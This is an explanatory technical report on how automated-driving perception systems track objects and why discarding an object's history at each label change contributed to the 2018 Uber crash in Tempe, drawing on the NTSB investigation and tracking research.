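# Why perception systems that keep revising a label can discard the object's history

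## How a driving system turns sensor readings into labels, tracks and forecasts

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but changed its classification of her several times, and that it was designed to ignore an object's earlier positions after each change.

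An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without continuous human control. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Perception finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and velocities, prediction forecasts their movements over several seconds, planning chooses the car's trajectory, and control converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The Tempe fault occurred where perception, which itself has several steps, passes its results to prediction.

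### From sensor readings to a forecast

Suppose a car is approaching a woman who is walking a bicycle at 1.4 metres per second across the road from the left. The car's lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a cloud of points. Its radar does something similar with radio waves, and its cameras supply images. The software uses these data to produce detections. A detection is a report, based on one moment of sensor data, that something is at a particular place, usually given as a box with a position, size and orientation.

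Classification gives the box a label, or class, which is the kind of object the system reports. Uber's system had four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", for unknown objects. The documentation for Autoware, an open-source driving system, lists twelve in *Perception component design*, including car, bicycle, pedestrian, animal, hazard and unknown. Many detectors produce the box and the label together, and *To New Beginnings*, a survey of perception software by Stratil, Fent and colleagues (2025), defines object detection as doing both. But a system can also find objects without labelling them, as Autoware's clustering step does by grouping neighbouring lidar points.

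A tenth of a second later, the sensors deliver new data and the detector produces a new list of boxes. Because the list doesn't link the woman's new box to her old one, the system uses a step called association to decide which new detection belongs to which existing track. A track is the system's running record of one object, with its estimated position and velocity. The software typically projects each track forward to the present and looks for a detection close to the projected position. In some trackers, the matching rules also depend on the label.

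A detection that matches no track starts a new one. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (Schäfer, Alrifaee and Hashemi, 2025) describes a tracker that uses a single pole-mounted lidar at the University of Alberta. Its software sets a new track's velocity to zero, its probability of being a real object to 0.5 and its class to "other". The software deletes a track after one second without a matching detection, but waits up to two seconds where a fixed obstacle blocks the view.

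When association succeeds, the tracker updates the record, usually with a Kalman filter. At each step, the filter predicts the object's present state from the previous one using a simple model of motion, then corrects that prediction towards the new measurement. The size of the correction depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. In the tracker of Schäfer and colleagues, the state has six entries (two for position, two for velocity, one for orientation and one for the rate of turning), but each measurement has only three (two for position and one for orientation), so the filter has to infer velocity from changes in position. Sun (2025), in *Building Towards End-to-End Machine Learning Autonomy*, an engineer's account of tracking at the robotaxi developer Motional, adds that the tracker must also decide when a track begins and ends. The tracking stage outputs a list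 of objects, each with an identifier, a position, a velocity and usually a label.

An object's tracking history is the set of past positions that later stages may use. The filter compresses this history into the current velocity estimate, and some software also keeps a list of earlier states. Schäfer and colleagues do both. They store the states from the last few seconds to calculate acceleration, and assume constant velocity when they have too few stored states.

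Path prediction forecasts where an object will be over the next few seconds. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) calls tracking essential to it, because the software needs an object's past states to estimate its speed and its place in the lane. The simplest forecast multiplies velocity by time. For the woman with the bicycle, it gives 4.2 metres in three seconds, roughly the width of one traffic lane in Tempe. If her velocity is recorded as zero, the same formula predicts that she will stay where she is. Practical systems use more than velocity. Autoware's predictor uses the tracked objects and a map to produce several possible paths, with a probability for each. Uber's predictor combined the tracking history with a goal, such as following the lane, that it inferred largely from the label.

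The forecasts go to the planner, which chooses the vehicle's steering, speed and braking. The control stage then turns those choices into commands. Autoware sends the planner each object's class, shape and predicted paths, along with a more primitive list of obstacle points. According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), messages between modules often carry only selected quantities, such as position, velocity, acceleration and distance. If the message describes the woman as stationary, a planner relying on it cannot recover the one second of walking that the sensors recorded.

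Newer systems separate these stages less sharply. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single large model whose parts exchange embeddings, long lists of numbers whose meaning the model learns in training. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data over time, and another predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. The model still outputs explicit objects, which Waymo uses for safety checks, simulation and evaluation. Stratil and colleagues describe implicit tracking, in which a network carries information from one moment to the next without giving any object a persistent identity. Such a network has no explicit track to delete or inspect, so engineers would have to look for lost history in the forecasts.

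### Why velocity takes several positions

A single lidar box contains no information about motion. Two boxes give a rough velocity, the change in position divided by the time between them. If each measured position is independently off by a typical 0.2 metres, two positions taken a tenth of a second apart give a velocity error of about 2.8 metres per second, twice the woman's walking speed. Fitting a straight line through eleven positions spanning a full second reduces the error to about 0.2 metres per second. A tracker that has followed her for a second can therefore detect that she is crossing, but if it starts again with two positions, it can hardly determine whether she is moving.

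Radar measures speed directly through the Doppler effect, the shift in frequency of a wave that bounces off a moving object, but it captures only motion along the line between the radar and the object. *Tangential Velocity Estimation Using Near-Field Automotive Radar Model* (Shifrin, Tabrikian and Bilik, 2025) gives this radial velocity as v_x sin θ + v_y cos θ, where v_x is the sideways velocity, v_y the forward velocity and θ the object's angle away from straight ahead. The woman is crossing at a right angle, so only the sideways term remains once the software has subtracted the car's own motion. If she is 10 degrees off centre, the radar measures 0.24 metres per second of her actual 1.4, and if she is straight ahead, it measures zero.

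According to Shifrin and colleagues, conventional automotive radars cannot estimate the sideways component of an object's velocity. Engineers normally obtain it by tracking the object over time, which adds delay. Shifrin and colleagues instead propose placing two groups of antennas far apart on the car and using small differences in Doppler shift between them, which they tested in simulation. *RaMOD* (2026), a method for finding moving objects in raw data from a single radar, still treats the sideways component as unobservable from Doppler. So when someone crosses in front of a car, their past positions are usually the main evidence of their sideways motion, the motion that matters most.

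### Why the label changes when the object does not

A classifier typically gives every class a score and reports the highest. When the top two scores are close, a small change in the image can swap them. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*. They ran a standard image detector on six consecutive frames, 0.04 seconds apart, from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The detector labelled a person as a cyclist in the first two frames and as a pedestrian in the third, although nobody could get off a bicycle in that time. In this report, a label change means a switch from one label to another while the physical object stays the same.

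Distance is one common cause, because distant objects return fewer lidar points. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) measured how many points four roadside lidar sensors received from different road users. With the best sensor, a bicycle at about 20 metres returned roughly as many points as a car at 40 metres. Below 40 points, a target generally looked like a sparse moving cluster, and the annotators could not reliably determine its extent, position or orientation from a single frame. The weakest sensor received fewer than 40 points from a car beyond about 20 metres, while the best still received more than 40 past 80 metres. Day and night counts were typically within 4% of each other. The sensors stood beside the road, so these distances do not apply directly to a lidar on a car's roof, though it too receives fewer points from objects farther away.

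A partial view has a similar effect. In the same measurements, a parked vehicle between the sensor and a passing car removed a median of 52% of the car's points for one lidar and 78 to 90% for the other three. The remaining points can also form a misleading shape. Schäfer and colleagues classify an object by comparing its estimated length and width with the typical dimensions of each class. Their size estimate builds up over successive frames, and the class probabilities shift with it, so a partly visible object can start with one label and get another as more of it appears. The second label may well be better, since a label change often reflects new information about the object.

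The categories can also be ambiguous. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) examines how people label road users in the images used to train pedestrian detectors. Annotators usually label someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and someone riding one as a rider. Someone sitting on a bicycle at a traffic light could be either, so a widely used rule counts anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian. When the foot is hidden, as it is in many images, annotators disagree, and more care would not help because the image does not show which label is correct. A detector trained on these labels learns an unclear boundary between pedestrians and riders, and a person walking a bicycle falls on that boundary.

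Sensors can also disagree. In Tempe, the radar's first detection produced the label "vehicle", and the lidar's first detection, 0.4 seconds later, produced "other". A system that combines sensors needs a rule for such cases. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes Uber's as a priority scheme that favoured certain tracking methods and also considered how recent each observation was. Under such a rule, the reported label can change merely because a different sensor supplied the latest observation. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, the tracking module of the same open-source system, accepts up to twelve streams of detections and has a setting for each that controls whether the tracker relies on its labels.

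Averaging over a few frames removes flicker that lasts for one frame, but some of this flicker lasts longer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition on in-car hardware, describes a partly hidden sign whose label alternates between two similar classes over several seconds, despite weighted voting across recent frames. The whole encounter in Tempe also lasted several seconds. Designers therefore have to assume that some objects will reach the car before their labels settle.

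### Three questions that a design can run together

Stratil and colleagues summarize scene understanding as "Where is what, going where?" This combines three questions that rest on different evidence. To decide whether a new detection is the same object as before, the system mainly checks whether it lies where the old track should be by now. It estimates how the object is moving from positions and times, and what kind of thing it is from shape, size and appearance.

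The tracker of Schäfer and colleagues stores each object's motion, size, probability of existing and class in separate entries. Its motion model is class-agnostic, meaning it works the same way whatever the object's label. The researchers chose this model partly because it is hard to classify objects reliably from lidar points in real time. When the class entry in such a record changes from bicycle to pedestrian, the velocity entry stays the same.

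The central claim is that a change in an object's label is not, by itself, a reason to discard what the system has worked out about the object's identity and motion. Relabeling the woman does not make her measured position from a second ago less accurate, even if the system called her a vehicle at the time. Her average velocity since then is her change in position divided by the elapsed time, and that calculation doesn't use her label. A design that drops those positions from the forecast when her label changes performs a history reset, which is any event after which a stage stops using an object's earlier positions, whether or not the data still exist.

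A label change can mean that the tracker has confused two objects. If a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van and the tracker attaches the new detection to the van's track, the label will change, and the van's history should not be carried over to the pedestrian. A sudden jump in position or size would point to this mistake, and the tracker can check for both. A new label can also create a false jump in position if the system assumes a standard size for each class, because trackers often take an object's position to be the centre of its box. Schäfer and colleagues found a typical position error of about half a metre for their test car and traced a significant part of it to wrong dimensions. This is a reason to correct the old positions or trust them somewhat less rather than discard them, since a person who has crossed most of a lane has moved several times that far.

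Discarding an object's history can also make its label harder to settle. One image that Schwirten and colleagues examined showed a figure so faint that nobody could say with certainty whether it was a person. In such cases, they suggest tracking the figure through a sequence of images for more evidence.

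## What the Tempe car recorded in the last 5.6 seconds

Elaine Herzberg, the 49-year-old woman who died in Tempe, was walking east across the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018. She was crossing at a place with no crosswalk, with a bicycle at her left side. A 2017 Volvo XC90 was approaching in the right-hand through lane at just under 45 mph, the speed limit. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had equipped the car with a driving system still in development, which had been in control for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

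The fullest account is the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave investigators the driving system's recorded data and a playback of its sensor output, which they used to compile a timeline. The system reported no sensor failure or other fault during the trip. When its radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 350 feet ahead of the car and 10 feet out from the median. Nothing blocked the car's view of her from then until the impact.

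### The log

Each entry in the log applies until a later one replaces it. The first label came from the radar and all the others from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | System action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar detects her for the first time; no tracking history or velocity available |
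| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Label change; no tracking history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car | Label holds; forecast uses tracking history and a lane-following goal |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | No tracking history after each label change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Label change; no tracking history |
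| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | Label holds; forecast uses tracking history and a lane-following goal |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Label change; system plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path | Label change; steering plan no longer possible; system finds an emergency and suppresses braking |
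| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Suppression ends; alert sounds; system starts a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez takes the steering wheel, which disengages the system |
| 0 | | | Impact at about 39 mph |

The car held 44 to 45 mph until shortly before the 1.5-second entry, then began to slow. It was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, not for Herzberg, under a plan the system had made 3.6 seconds before impact.

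Some accounts give a different sequence. *Savvy* (2024), a paper on the architecture of trustworthy autonomous vehicles, repeats earlier figures, in which the sensors detected Herzberg 6 seconds before the crash, first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle, and the software decided 1.3 seconds before the crash that the car had to brake. The text of the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives "other" as the initial label, but its table starts with the radar's "vehicle".

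The log contains good evidence that Herzberg was crossing the road. According to the NTSB, she had just entered the left through lane 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact. The left lane was 13.6 feet wide, so she had moved roughly 4 metres sideways in 2.4 seconds, or about 1.7 metres per second. Throughout that time, the system predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel north along the left lane.

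### What a label change did to her history

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and the goal it inferred from the object's label. When the label changed, the system "no longer considered the tracking history of that object when generating a new trajectory", according to the NTSB.

This rule applied to forecasting. It withheld Herzberg's earlier positions from the prediction stage, but the NTSB states that the system continued to track her until the impact.

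Other descriptions blur this distinction. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), a paper on responsibility for AI-based systems, says that information about her path "was lost" each time the classification changed. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says the car treated her as a new object and therefore could not track her previous trajectory. The NTSB's own analysis encourages this reading because it also describes the system as perceiving a new object after each change. The statements are compatible if "new" means new to the part of the software that made forecasts. Neither NTSB report describes the software closely enough to establish whether it deleted the old positions or merely ignored them, but either would be a history reset.

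The 5.2-second entry is a less certain example than the later ones because the source changed from radar to lidar at the same moment as the label changed from "vehicle" to "other". The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes the missing history to this being the lidar's first detection of the object. The radar had already estimated a speed, but the lidar-based record began without one. That could just as well have been a failure to connect the two sensors' reports as an effect of the label rule. From 4.2 seconds onwards, all the labels came from the lidar, and the log links the missing history to the label changes.

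When a label held, the forecast could use history again, but there was little of it. Tracking history appears in the log at 3.9 seconds, 0.3 seconds after a label change, and at 2.5 seconds, 0.1 seconds after another. If the software counted only positions recorded since the label change, the second forecast used about two lidar readings, too few to show reliably that Herzberg was walking.

### What the software expected of each label

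Without the object's history, the software predicted its path from a goal that depended on its label. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane with the traffic, and could predict the same for a bicycle. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal. It treated their current position as fixed and classed them as possible obstacles only if that position was directly in the car's path.

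The software could give pedestrians near a crosswalk the goal of crossing. Elsewhere it gave them no explicit goal, although it might still predict that someone would cross mid-block if it had continually labelled them a pedestrian and could use their observed velocity. The NTSB states in its analysis that the system could identify pedestrians but did not give them the goal of jaywalking. But IEEE Spectrum reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and some of the NTSB's other wording also suggests this.

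Because of that design, even the correct label might not have helped much if it had arrived late. If the lidar had labelled Herzberg a pedestrian instead of a bicycle at 2.6 seconds, the change would have removed her earlier positions from the forecast, and the new label would have come with no goal because she was far from a crosswalk. The software would have had to keep the pedestrian label while it collected new positions. The two rules were worse in combination because observed motion was the only basis for predicting that a pedestrian in the middle of a block would cross, and every label change discarded the record of that motion.

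The reset can't explain every wrong forecast in the log. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds, the label stayed "other". The lidar was collecting positions all that time, but the forecast remained stationary, as the rule for "other" required. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds, the label stayed "bicycle". The software was using tracking history again by then, and Herzberg was walking across the left lane, but the software still forecast that she would travel along it because of the assumption that bicycles follow lanes.

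A record of four or five seconds would have included the pedestrian's movement across most of the road, which is hard to reconcile with riding along one lane. But it is unknown whether that history would have changed the predicted path, because the NTSB does not describe how the software weighed an object's past movement against its goal.

The system's forecasts for newly relabelled objects weren't entirely consistent either. When it changed the label to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds and to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, it first forecast that the object would stay still, and forecast movement along the lane only at the next entry. When it changed the label to "bicycle" at 1.2 seconds, it forecast movement along the lane immediately. The NTSB doesn't explain the difference, but notes that path prediction relied on numerous factors beyond those in its table.

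At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system had just used lidar data to relabel Herzberg as "other", and it forecast that she would stay still. She was partly in the car's lane, so the system planned to pass her on the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking from the car's left to its right, into the space the plan needed. Within 0.3 seconds, the plan was no longer possible.

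By 1.2 seconds before impact, she was in the car's lane, and the lidar had labelled her a bicycle again. The software predicted that the bicycle would travel along that lane. The system then detected the danger because she was already in the car's path, but it had never predicted that she would cross.

### The second without braking

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software began what Uber called action suppression, holding back any planned braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second.

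Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced this delay because it was concerned that false alarms might make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. According to the log, the alert to the operator sounded one second after the delay began, 0.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum, however, reported that the system alerted the driver at the same time as it suppressed braking.

After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound the alert and begin slowing gradually, even if braking hard would have reduced the speed of the impact. In Tempe, avoiding Herzberg required more braking than the limits allowed at both the start and the end of the delay, so the system never braked hard.

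A rough calculation suggests that removing the delay alone would have changed little. With jerk limited to 5 metres per second cubed, the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the maximum deceleration the software permitted. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have slowed by about 8 mph. It lost about 4 mph anyway by slowing for the turn. Tempe police found that the same car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road, considerably harder than the software would.

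The delay and the label rule both arose because perception was unreliable. Uber's engineers did not trust the system's hazard detection enough to let it brake hard immediately. That caution might have been reasonable if the system usually recognized hazards several seconds ahead. But the resets and the goal rules helped postpone recognition of this hazard until the last 1.2 seconds, and the delay used up most of the remaining time.

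### The other protections

Vasquez was the main protection against such failures. Video from inside the car shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

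The lighting does not appear to excuse the crash. Four days later, at the same time of night, police drove the same car at 5 mph towards an officer who stood in the road with a bicycle, wearing dark clothes like Herzberg's. The officer driving could see the figure from 637 feet away, though the low speed and knowing what to look for made the test easier than the real situation. The NTSB also noted that the car was finishing a curve when its radar first detected Herzberg, and that even an attentive driver might not have noticed her until the road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact.

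The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could warn the driver and brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brake controller had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

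Volvo later simulated how its own system would have performed across 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. In the simulations, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which is optimistic for a dark road. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which, according to the NTSB, the system could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

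Volvo's result has some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, re-created the crash scenario on a closed course with the same model of car at the same speed and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the Volvo system was, in hindsight, better able than Uber's to detect a pedestrian in those conditions.

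Uber had also weakened human oversight of its test cars. The cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to make notes about the system's behaviour. In the autumn of 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. In the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber's driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to safety.

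### What the NTSB named as the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It then listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture:

- Its procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate.
- Its oversight of operators was ineffective.
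- It had no adequate way to counter automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

The NTSB cited two further factors. Herzberg, whose blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, had crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's transportation department had not sufficiently overseen automated vehicle testing.

This statement omits the label rule, the missing goal for pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block, the suppression of braking and the inactive Volvo system, all of which the NTSB covered elsewhere in the report. In its analysis, the NTSB attributed the failed forecast to three factors combined: the system never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, did not use tracking history after a label change, and could not assign a goal of jaywalking. In its formal findings, the NTSB criticized Uber for not managing the risk that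 the system would misclassify a pedestrian and predict the wrong path. It also concluded that the braking design and the deactivation of Volvo's system increased the risk of testing on public roads. None of the 19 findings mentions the label rule specifically.

This emphasis arose because the NTSB expected an experimental driving system to make errors and judged Uber mainly on whether other protections would catch them. Some of these errors were easy to foresee, since Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported people crossing mid-block, and operator training covered such encounters. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called the actions of both the driving system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem" at Uber, according to FenderBender's *Feds Take Uber to Task for Fatal 2018 Crash* (2019).

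This is a sound way to judge a test programme, but it doesn't make the software fault minor. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash despite the label rule, and Volvo's automatic braking might have too. A car with no operator has fewer chances to recover from a bad prediction. The Tempe evidence supports only the claim that the label rule was one of three reasons the system failed to predict Herzberg's path, and that this failure was one of several that had to coincide for her to die.

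The courts also dealt mainly with the operator. Ryan et al. recount that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and that the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family out of court. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

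The NTSB's recommendations did not tell developers how to handle label changes either. The NTSB asked Uber to finish introducing a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks. Aurora, which later acquired Uber's self-driving division, said in an interview it published (Aurora, 2021) that the NTSB had closed this recommendation with the rare rating "Exceeds Recommended Action". The NTSB also asked the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require companies testing automated vehicles to submit safety reports, and to evaluate those reports. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives no closing date for either request to NHTSA.

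### Uber's changes and its simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. By then it had changed the software to use all of an object's previous locations when generating trajectories, even if the label had changed. The software still used the label to supply possible goals.

Uber made several other changes along with this one. The software began to treat crossing in the middle of a block as a possible goal for pedestrians. Uber changed how the system combined information from its sensors. It shortened the one-second braking delay in stages and then removed it, and it allowed hard braking even when that would only soften an impact. It also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, so that the brakes could reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared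 in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. It moved its own radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on. Each car again carried two operators, and a camera system alerted the one in the driver's seat if they looked away for several seconds.

Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms. That is encouraging, since false alarms were the reason for the delay, but the result came from driving at no more than 25 mph. At that speed a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so the system can wait longer before deciding whether a hazard is real.

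The NTSB also asked Uber what difference the changes would have made in Tempe, so Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. The software also predicted that she would cross into the car's path, began braking more than 4 seconds before that time, and prevented the collision.

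Uber tested its own repairs, and the NTSB attributes the result to Uber. The test compared two whole versions of the software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the September version included the changes described above "as well as other changes", so the benefit could have come from any of them or from several together.

The new label rule may not explain the result, because it matters only when a label changes, and the improved software had the right label by 4.5 seconds before impact. If the label then held, the rule could have preserved only the 1.1 seconds of history between the radar's first detection and the correct classification. After that, a stable pedestrian label and the new goal of crossing could have produced the right forecast even under the old rule.

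To measure the effect of keeping the object's history, Uber would have had to replay the original sequence of changing labels through the old software and alter only the label rule. Neither NTSB report describes such a test.

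## How a change of label breaks or empties a track

Uber's software applied its label rule after tracking, when it prepared a forecast. Other systems use labels inside the tracker, where a change of label can end an object's track and start a new one with no history.

### The tracking loop

Most trackers for driving use tracking by detection, which links a detector's boxes from frame to frame. *SimpleTrack* (Pang, Li and Wang, 2021) divides this work into four parts: cleaning up the detector's boxes, predicting motion, associating boxes with tracks, and deciding when tracks begin and end. The tracker *Easy-Poly* (2025) has much the same parts.

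Chiu, Prioletti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving*, give the mathematics of a typical loop. Their tracker stores 11 numbers for each object: three for position, one for orientation, three for the size of the box, and four for the change in position and orientation since the last frame. In every frame it goes through six steps:

1. Predict. The tracker moves each object forward at constant velocity, μ̂ = Aμ, where μ is the current estimate and the matrix A adds the velocity to the position. The uncertainty grows to Σ̂ = AΣAᵀ + Q, where Σ is the covariance (the expected size of the errors and how they vary together) and Q allows for unknown accelerations.
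2. Gate. The tracker measures how far each new box o lies from each prediction, using the Mahalanobis distance √((o − Hμ̂)ᵀS⁻¹(o − Hμ̂)). H selects the entries that the detector measures, and S = HΣ̂Hᵀ + R adds the detector's own noise, R. This distance compares the gap with the expected error, so a gap of one metre counts for less when the track is uncertain. The tracker rejects pairs beyond a fixed limit.
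3. Match. It accepts the closest remaining pair, then the next closest, using each box and each track only once. Many other trackers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of pairs with the lowest total cost.
4. Update. It corrects each matched track to μ = μ̂ + K(o − Hμ̂). The gain K = Σ̂HᵀS⁻¹ is larger when the prediction is less certain than the detection.
5. Create. An unmatched box starts a tentative track, which the tracker confirms after matches in three consecutive frames.
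6. Delete. The tracker ends a track after two consecutive frames without a match.

None of these equations contains a label. Designers add labels at several points, usually for good reasons.

### Where the label enters

A change of label breaks a track most directly when the tracker allows matches only within a class. *CORT* (Cittadini, De Siena and Buttazzo, 2024) uses this restriction to save time. The work of the Hungarian algorithm grows with the cube of the number of objects, so matching six objects together takes about 216 steps, while matching three classes of two objects each takes 24. In a simulated street with two cars, two buses and two motorbikes, its tracker took 1.56 milliseconds for matching, while an older tracker, DeepSORT, took 12.51. But it took only 1.94 milliseconds when all six objects were cars and couldn't be split by class. Most of the saving in this test therefore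 came from comparing the objects' appearance only when their positions didn't settle the match.

*CAMO-MOT* (2022), a tracker that combines cameras and lidar, adds a very large penalty to any match between categories, because confusion between nearby objects of different kinds often causes tracking failures in crowded scenes.

The restriction causes trouble when the label is wrong. Cittadini and colleagues describe a car that the detector labels as a bus two frames after the car appears. The car's track has no detection to match, so the filter carries it forward by prediction alone, while the bus detection starts a tentative track. Three frames later, the detector labels the object as a car again. The researchers treat this mainly as a problem of extra computation. They suggest discarding detections with low confidence, since the filter can bridge a few missing frames. That would help with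 a brief, uncertain mistake, but not with a wrong label that the detector reports with high confidence for a full second.

The same thing happens in real recordings. *Quasi-Dense Similarity Learning for Multiple Object Tracking* (2020) presents a tracker that compares appearance but also requires matched objects to have the same category. In one example, a cyclist's bicycle is hidden from view, the label changes from "rider" to "pedestrian", and the tracker fails to match the person before and after the change. *QDTrack* (2022), an extended version of that work, shows a pickup truck whose identity changes when its label switches between "truck" and "car". The tracker recognizes the truck again once the labels match.

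A wrong label does not always break the track. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) compares two trackers that received the same detections of a bus. One, GHOST, broke the track and gave the bus a new identity, which the paper attributes to the detector's wrong class. The other followed the bus throughout and corrected the label. This is a single example, but it suggests that the outcome depends on how the tracker uses the label as well as on the detector's mistake.

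Labels can also affect the gate. *3D Multi-Object Tracking Employing MS-GLMB Filter for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses a different measurement noise for each class, with higher values for larger objects. Suppose a new box lies one metre from the predicted position, and the gate accepts boxes within three typical errors. If the typical error is 0.5 metres for a vehicle and 0.25 metres for a pedestrian, the box is two errors away and passes under the first label, but is four errors away and fails under the second. A label change can therefore break a track even where no rule forbids matches between classes.

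Some designs also use a different motion model for each class. A model for cars might store heading and turning rate, while one for pedestrians stores velocity in two directions. When the label changes, the software must either convert the old estimate into the new form or start again, and starting again is simpler to program.

The problem can also start when the software removes duplicate boxes. Detectors often place several overlapping boxes on one object, so the software keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that overlap it too much, a step called non-maximum suppression. When Pang and colleagues made this step stricter on Waymo's public driving data, it removed 51% of the vehicle boxes, but the share of real vehicles detected fell only from 78% to 74%.

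If the software compares only boxes with the same label, a "pedestrian" box and a "bicycle" box on the same woman both survive and may start two tracks. The planner then receives two objects instead of one, though each track may keep some history. If the software compares all boxes, only the higher-scoring one survives. That avoids the duplicate, but a small change in the scores can switch her label from one frame to the next.

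The confirmation rule doesn't depend on the label, but it makes every broken track more harmful. The rule keeps false alarms from reaching the planner, and it normally has little effect on real objects. Pang and colleagues found that waiting for confirmation added only about half a percentage point to the share of vehicles missed. In the traffic-sign study *Beyond Benchmarks*, adding a tracker to another team's detector withheld 7.4% of the detections, mostly low-confidence ones whose tracks were still unconfirmed. But an object that starts a new track at every label change has to wait for confirmation each time.

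Even repairing a broken track afterwards can depend on the label. *Geometry Beats Estimated Depth* (2026) describes a system that tracks people and forklifts with several cameras, then joins fragments of broken tracks. It joins two fragments if the later one begins soon after the earlier one ends and close to where the object should have been by then. Joining fragments raised the system's association score from 14.53 to 16.71 out of 100. But the system joins only fragments of the same class, so it cannot repair a break in which the label changed permanently.

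### A woman whom the tracker never confirms

Suppose a tracker matches detections only to tracks of the same class, confirms a track after three consecutive detections and deletes it after two consecutive misses. It has followed the woman with the bicycle for ten frames under the label "bicycle". From frame 11 on, the detector labels her a pedestrian. In frame 11, the bicycle track misses a match and a tentative pedestrian track begins. In frame 12, the bicycle track misses again and the tracker deletes it. In frame 13, the pedestrian track receives its third detection and the tracker confirms it, but it contains only three positions instead of the ten in the deleted track.

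That interruption is short, but if her label switches every two frames, each new track receives two detections, then none for two frames, and the tracker deletes it. The tracker never again confirms a track for her, although the detector finds her in every frame.

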